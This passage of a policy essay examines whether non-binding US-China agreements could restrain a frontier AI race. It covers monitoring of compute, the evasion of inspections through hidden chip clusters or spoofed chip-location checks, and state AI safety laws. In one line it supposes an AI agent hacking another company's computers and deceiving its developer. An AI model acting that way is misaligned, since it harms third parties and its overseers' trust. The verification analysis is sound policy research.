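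In Gan's model, a 32 per cent chance of finding a breach in time is enough to remove the gain from cheating, because cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an undetected breach 3.2 and a detected one 1.0. As the time available to find a breach shrinks, countries need more monitoring to maintain that chance, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In the main example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement.

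These dates depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration. Deterrence at 32 per cent also means that a government that cheated would succeed about two times in three. The model counts overtaking the paused leader as a victory, but in the same simulation the leader reaches the final milestone first after the pause ends. Cheating would benefit a government only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, for instance in a military crisis. The general point, that a pause becomes harder to police as chips accumulate, doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

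In the simpler example, the time a state has to find a breach depends on how patient governments are. If a period is three months, a state has 18 months at *d* = 0.9 and nine months at *d* = 0.8.

### How the leaders describe the risk

According to Berkowitz, Donald Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. His public statements, including his dismissal of existential warnings as a hoax, fit a race for a large prize much better than one that risks a shared disaster. Xi Jinping's language is more cautious. According to China's account of the September talks, reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. But a government can usually hope to control misuse on its own, and worrying about misuse is not the same as believing that a race would end in disaster for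 both sides.

Beijing may not believe there is a race to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) contends that so far "only Washington appears to be promulgating the narrative". If so, China may expect to gain less from racing alone than American officials assume. The evidence is mixed, since the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. American officials are unlikely to rely on the distinction between a company's plan and state policy.

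The arrangement the two governments set up in September fits ordinary rivalry with some fear of accidents. Neither leader has publicly described the kind of danger that would put his country in the table's third row.

### What inspectors could see

Frontier training needs many specialised chips, which few companies can make. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory used with them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could count new chips at the factory and follow them to their destinations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could start visiting declared sites, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments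 let them in. A chip's response time to servers around the world could also show roughly where it is, but anyone who extracted its secret key could fake the response.

Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026) think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough and high upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

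They measure sites in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power based on an Nvidia chip. The table combines their findings with an estimate of how long a hidden cluster would need for training runs of two sizes. The estimate assumes that each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and that a training run achieves a third of that rate.

| Hidden cluster | What an outsider would see | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
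|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | Cooling equipment like a hospital's | 5 weeks | 9½ years |
| 10,000 chips | Large chillers and a steady 10-megawatt load | 3½ days | 11 months |
| 100,000 chips | A site that is difficult to conceal | 8 hours | 5 weeks |

Whether a violation would be detected therefore depends heavily on where governments set the limit. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. To reach 10^26, a violator would need a large site or would have to run a smaller one for most of a year. A cluster that satellites would probably miss could reach 10^24 in five weeks. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its satellite images but missed all four of the smaller ones. A cluster of fewer than about 100 chips fits inside a shipping container.

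Those results apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out. But their size limits come from a single published analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better than researchers using open sources.

The speed of detection depends on how a state cheats. Building a new site gives some warning, because satellites can watch the construction, and Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Secretly diverting chips from an existing site gives no such warning. Inspectors stationed there could spot missing chips within days, but an outside intelligence service might take months or never find out.

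Inspectors would also have to know what declared chips were doing. An operator could keep a log of its work, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both governments trust. The operator would then have to show that too few chip-hours remained unaccounted for to complete a forbidden training run. Another option is to restrict the flow of data between groups of chips, because training on many chips needs far more communication than answering users' questions. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design one kind of secure monitoring device in under two years and fit it to existing chips. They also judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before use. In their view, inspectors can often make up for missing technology with more access, for example by entering a building that sensors can't yet monitor well enough.

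The researchers working on a secret project could also expose it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. He suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does with 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and offering them and their families asylum. Inspectors could interview researchers and search suspect sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its members a right to demand such searches, but no member has ever used it. Nobody can say how quickly these measures would expose a breach. It might take a week if an unhappy engineer reports it, or years if the team is small and loyal.

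### What is harder to see

Better algorithms let a developer build the same model with less computing power, so any fixed limit on training gradually becomes less effective. Such a limit therefore also needs some restriction on research. That research leaves few traces because it consists largely of people thinking, writing code and running small experiments. Scher cites a study that found developers had produced about half of the innovations in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. No method could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

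Larger experiments give inspectors a second chance to detect this research. Many ideas that work on a few chips fail on thousands, so a team that wants to build more advanced AI eventually has to test them at scale. But AI systems may soon do most of this research, and a copy of a model is much easier to hide than a laboratory full of people.

A company's internal use of its models is also hard to observe. A developer can train a model and use it for months on its own research before the public hears of it. Outsiders who estimate the gap between American and Chinese models mostly compare released models, so the real gap could be larger or smaller. Limits on communication between chips would not help here. A model designing its successor and a model answering customers can look similar from outside, and telling them apart would require reading some of their output. Companies would object on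 grounds of trade secrets and customers' privacy.

Armed forces and intelligence agencies would object even more strongly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with some of the strictest controls proposed, provides for less invasive monitoring at sensitive sites such as military data centres. That makes the treaty easier to accept but weakens monitoring at some of the sites where a government would be most likely to cheat.

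### A prisoner's dilemma or a shared danger

People who doubt that states would hold back usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, the structure that Downs and colleagues saw in tariffs. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a unilateral halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". On this view, even two cautious leaders could know that a mutual pause would be better and still be unable to trust each other to keep it.

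Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reply that the game changes if leaders fear losing control of AI enough. In their model, two states choose whether to race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. The result depends mainly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. They find four possibilities:

- If both states think the cost of catastrophe low, both race.
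- At a higher cost, each would pause if it expected the other to, but neither wants to be the only one.
- In some cases where one state is well ahead, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake.
- If both think the cost very high, each pauses whatever the other does.

The two states are most likely to race when they are nearly level, a worrying finding given how small the gap between them has become. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain less of an advantage.

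Roussel and colleagues believe that the race is increasingly seen as dangerous. They point to expert statements and polls, including one in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. Two of the colleagues work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised some of the statements and campaigns for a ban. Their evidence comes mostly from researchers and the public, but the decision to hold back would rest with two governments whose leaders have not expressed the same concern.

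A third possibility, bleaker than the prisoner's dilemma, is that some governments may think a race better for everyone than a pause, because they expect large benefits and little danger. In each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 each, and two who both play safe earn only 1. But unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, two safe players earn 59 each, while two unsafe ones earn 68 each multiplied by their chance of surviving. Once the risk passes about 13 per cent, both would have done better to play safe, although unsafe play still earns more in every round. A government that puts the danger below its own equivalent of that threshold has no reason to want a promise to hold back.

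Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result with two companies whose profits end if either one causes a disaster. They think the result might also apply to the United States and China. The risk depends on how far the most advanced company is ahead of progress in safety, so a company that races alone endangers itself too. When the risk is low, the companies race, and when it is high, only restraint is stable. In between, both racing and restraint are stable, and each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A promise without penalties could matter most in this middle range, because it can change what each side expects. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because the longer a company can hide a new model, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds.

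## What would make a non-binding AI norm hold?

Two rival governments may both prefer restraint and still race, because neither can see what the other is doing or punish it for cheating. Governments can reduce both problems without a treaty, though most ways of doing so require someone to give up a veto or make a sacrifice at home.

### Duties that a reviewer could grade

Evaluators can grade a country against FATF's recommendations because these spell out what its laws should contain. The AI summit texts contain hardly anything that a reviewer could grade. A gradable commitment would specify who must act, what they must do and by when. For example, each government could require any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to report a loss of control within 15 days, and would then pass a summary to the other governments within another 15 days.

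Reviewers from other countries would check every year whether the rule existed and whether companies followed it, then publish a grade. Opposition parties, journalists and companies that already report could then press a government that got a low grade. The G7 or the G20 would have to agree on the duty and let the reviewers publish grades without the government's consent. The OECD is the obvious host, since it already collects developers' reports for the G7 and runs peer reviews in other fields. The safety institutes have staff who could do the reviews.

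Such a duty is hard to draft. California's frontier AI law counts a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it kills or injures someone. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anybody would usually fall outside the definition, unless it had deceived its developer or done enormous damage. A country with a rule like that could have several alarming accidents and still get a perfect grade. Somebody also has to act on a bad grade, and nobody did when the EU failed its Basel assessment.

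### From the Seoul pledges to American state law

A government can't easily be sued for ignoring a declaration, but it can fine a company that ignores a statute. On 21 May 2024, the day before ministers issued their statement in Seoul, 16 companies made a set of safety pledges, and more had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The last promise goes further than any a government has made about frontier AI.

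In September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The legislature said it acted because the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough, according to the law's text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

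SB 53 does not include the promise not to release a dangerous model. It makes companies follow their own frameworks, so a company that wrote the promise into its framework would have to keep it. But the company could also rewrite the framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued for stronger federal rules and pointed to New York's RAISE bill, which then would have required companies to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027 and makes large developers publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours.

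Illinois went further on outside checks with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and, unlike California, order it to withdraw a model.

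### How far the pledges caused the laws

The sponsors of SB 53 said openly that they were building on the pledges. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, says that it "codifies these voluntary commitments". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate promises into enforceable public accountability.

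The dates don't support a stronger claim, because lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento were already pursuing rules before companies made their promises at Seoul. EU negotiators settled their rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, five months before Seoul. Wiener introduced an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report stressed transparency, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that this may have encouraged Wiener to try again.

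The pledges probably had more influence on what SB 53 contained. After a veto, Wiener needed duties that companies would struggle to oppose, and he could draw them from the companies' own promises. Anthropic backed the bill, but an analysis for the California State Assembly shows that several technology trade groups opposed it or wanted amendments, so part of the industry preferred to keep even these modest duties voluntary. The law changed little for companies that already published good frameworks, and most of its effect should fall on those that didn't.

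Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed laws of their own, and no foreign government could veto any of them. They have three weaknesses:

- California's penalties stop at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.
- American states have little hold over Chinese laboratories that have no offices or assets there.
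- Congress could override all three laws, and some members have already tried to block state rules on AI.

### What the companies promised in the autumn of 2026

The latest American pledges followed a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over the hack. In September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House, promising internal controls, independent assessments and review by a committee of each company's board. Donald Trump called it "morally binding", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, but announced no means of enforcing it. In October his new AI task force told the companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

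The task force and the companies then added dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that a safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls are due by 31 December, and minimum internal standards by 31 January. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board committee's meeting by then. Dates make the pledge much easier to check, since a reporter can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor. But the companies have set no date by which an auditor must finish.

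Avani Desai, who runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, asked a fair question in *Schellman CEO* (2026): who audits the auditors? An auditor who depends on a developer for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Illinois passed its audit law two months before the White House accord, so in this case the legal duty came before the pledge. The companies' first audits may show whether the work is feasible before it becomes compulsory.

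King Charles gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland, also in September, and on 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, which organised the talks, published ten Dumfries House Principles. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and under human control. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) adds that people should stay responsible for the most consequential decisions. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says they aren't meant to prescribe a regulatory system. The principles seem to include no dates, thresholds or reviewer, so it would be hard to show that a signatory had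 broken them.

Vague company pledges have disappointed before. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Five months later, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

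### Markets, chips and the countries that control them

Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, points out that states and AI companies hold different kinds of power. The companies decide what to build and when to release it, while governments control markets and strategic supplies. A government that controls something developers need can make access depend on their conduct, as ports did with oil tankers. The EU already does this by requiring any developer that wants European customers to follow its rules. But the EU has little power over a model that an American company trains at home and uses only for its own research.

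Chips give more leverage, because nobody can train a frontier model without them. The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could sell advanced chips and chipmaking machines only to buyers who declare large training runs and admit inspectors. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also propose building limits into the chips, for instance licences that must be renewed for the chips to keep working. They concede that parts of the technology aren't ready, and they don't claim that governments are willing.

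So far the countries that control the supply of advanced chips show little interest in limiting themselves. Washington has used its chip controls mainly to stay ahead of China. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell one of its more advanced chips there in return for a 25 per cent share of the revenue, a condition unrelated to how the buyer uses the chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could in principle set conditions for American buyers, but both rely on American military protection. China has some leverage because it processes most of the world's rare earths, which chipmakers need.

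Some researchers therefore propose that the parties hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that either could halt the other's development by withholding its key. Punishment would then need neither consensus nor a court. Finke hopes for something similar but assumes it won't exist when an agreement starts. Each side would also give its rival an off switch that might work in a war. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected hidden controls in a chip it made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any.

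### Steps that either side can reverse

Bush and Gorbachev cut their tactical nuclear weapons through parallel announcements, and leaders could handle AI the same way. One government would take a modest step and say that it will continue only if the other matches it. Presidents can do this without legislative approval. Small steps also limit the temptation to cheat. In the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, halving the promised tariff cut reduces that temptation to a quarter.

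AI has one advantage here over fields such as climate policy, because a company that stops a training run can save its progress and resume the same day. Leaders should therefore offer steps they can withdraw, such as a pause in training above a certain size or a visit by foreign inspectors. They can't undo releasing a model's weights or explaining a new training method.

The United States and China could build an exchange of commitments on the AI rules they already have. Under an order that Trump signed in June 2026, developers can voluntarily give American security agencies 30 days to examine their most cyber-capable models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order doesn't let the government block a launch. China already requires companies to register generative AI services before offering them to the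 public, though largely to control political content. The two governments could promise to examine models for the same dangerous abilities, for the same number of days, and to tell each other when they had done so. Each would still have to trust the other's account of the results, and a false accusation could end the exchange as quickly as a real breach.

### Terms for leaving

The five summit texts have no exit clauses, because a government can abandon a declaration whenever it likes. It can also let a promise lapse, as the Seoul signatories did with their thresholds. An exit clause would at least oblige a government to announce that it was leaving, which would give its rivals some warning.

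Governments' views of AI risk may change quickly, and a government that feels trapped in an agreement is more likely to cheat, so a legitimate way out can protect the agreement. Finke proposes terms for expiry and withdrawal in an agreement among NATO members and China that would cap the computing power used to train AI. The cap would last five years while a new organisation drafted conditions for raising it. If the parties still couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. A party could leave early after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

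Finke chose a four-month notice period because a state outside the agreement could buy enough chips to match the leaders and then build a data centre in as little as four months. With a longer notice period, the members might have to watch it catch up. Four months is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that earlier researchers had compared.

A four-month notice period might also remove the advantage of leaving suddenly. A cluster of 100,000 chips can complete a run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks, so a rival that had kept its chips and staff ready could restart and finish one before the notice expired. This works only if the departing state announces its decision before it begins to prepare. If reputation is the main reason to comply, a government that has decided to leave may not care much about giving proper notice.

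A fixed term also weakens enforcement, because threats of future punishment lose their force as the agreement nears its end. If rivals need six months to discover a breach, a state that cheats in the last six months risks little. Finke notes that developers who expect the cap to lapse could spend its final stretch preparing for that. The option to extend helps, since nobody can be sure the agreement will end on schedule, but it also makes the renewal decision a target for lobbying.

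Older treaties offer little guidance. Finke examined eight sets of arms control and environmental agreements and found none that specified when its purpose would be achieved. They mostly regulate how states withdraw. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 by invoking "extraordinary events", and it has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement twice. Many governments still don't recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

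### Soft norms first, a treaty now, or neither

Supporters of soft norms argue that governments don't yet understand frontier AI well enough to write a good treaty, and that officials learn by working together. They can also point out that more ambitious plans have no backers. Chesterman writes that when governments discussed AI at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious institution.

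Others think there is no time for gradual confidence-building. Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty in 2025 because they feared that developers might build superintelligence before anyone knew how to control it. According to Finke, their conditions for lifting its restrictions include an established consensus that methods of aligning such systems work, strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that companies could pass critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. If that is right, a decade of confidence-building would take too long. But a treaty needs the signatures of two leaders who haven't described the danger in those terms. As a compromise, Finke proposes imposing the cap first and negotiating the conditions for ending it afterwards. The ozone negotiators instead agreed on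 research before restrictions.

Another worry is that voluntary texts take the place of stronger rules, because politicians can point to them as evidence that they have acted. Duball describes the September accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes, and quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the harm to Americans. The record so far is mixed. The Seoul pledges did not stop three American states from legislating, and probably made California's task easier. But Congress has still not passed a general law on frontier AI, and the accord gives opponents of one a new argument.

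The Trump administration sees new oversight bodies as the greater danger. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The administration argues that existing agencies already know their own fields, and that delay also harms people by keeping useful technology from them. Trump has said that outsiders would find it very hard to inspect such complex models. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had already made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step but noted that it leaves questions open.

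The point about obsolescence is sound, and California has ordered a yearly review of its definitions, including the 10^26 threshold, for that reason. The case for self-policing is weaker. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face hack, without effect. No existing American agency can inspect a Chinese laboratory, and the ability to do so is the main thing an international body would add.

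### When soft norms hardened

| Voluntary text | What followed | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents, 1985 | Treaty in 1986 | The Chernobyl disaster |
| Procedure for exporting hazardous chemicals, 1989 | Treaty in 1998 | Officials had tested it, and exporters gave up little |
| Company pledges in Seoul, 2024 | State laws from 2025 | Lawmakers already wanted rules |
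| Principles on forests, 1992 | No global treaty | Timber countries guarded their control |
| South China Sea declaration, 2002 | No code after 24 years | China gains from the present arrangement |
| Canada's code on generative AI, 2023 | No law | The bill lapsed in Parliament |

The nuclear case is the best evidence for starting with non-binding norms. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on what a government should tell its neighbours after a release of radioactive material. The Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours about Chernobyl until Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. Governments adopted a binding convention five months after the accident, and they could move that fast partly because the guidelines already contained much of what the convention needed.

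It also supports Chesterman's claim that major changes in international institutions require a crisis. The chemicals treaty is a partial exception, because no disaster forced governments to move from a voluntary procedure to a binding one. The voluntary procedure had run for nine years when they adopted the treaty, which became binding in 2004. But this change was much smaller than a limit on frontier AI would be, since both the procedure and the treaty let each importing country decide which chemicals to accept.

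Canada meant its voluntary code to cover the gap until Parliament passed an AI law. The bill died when the government ended the parliamentary session in January 2025, as Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) recount in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, but the code remained in place. On forests and the South China Sea, the governments with the most to lose opposed a binding rule at the start, and years of consultation didn't change their interests.

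These are well-known cases, not a random sample, and people tend to forget soft norms that faded away. Still, the cases suggest that a norm of reporting AI incidents could quickly become binding after a serious accident, particularly if Washington and Beijing had already agreed on what counts as one. These cases offer less support for a binding limit on training. The Soviet Union gave up almost nothing by promising to report its next nuclear accident, but a country that limited training after an AI accident might give up a lead.
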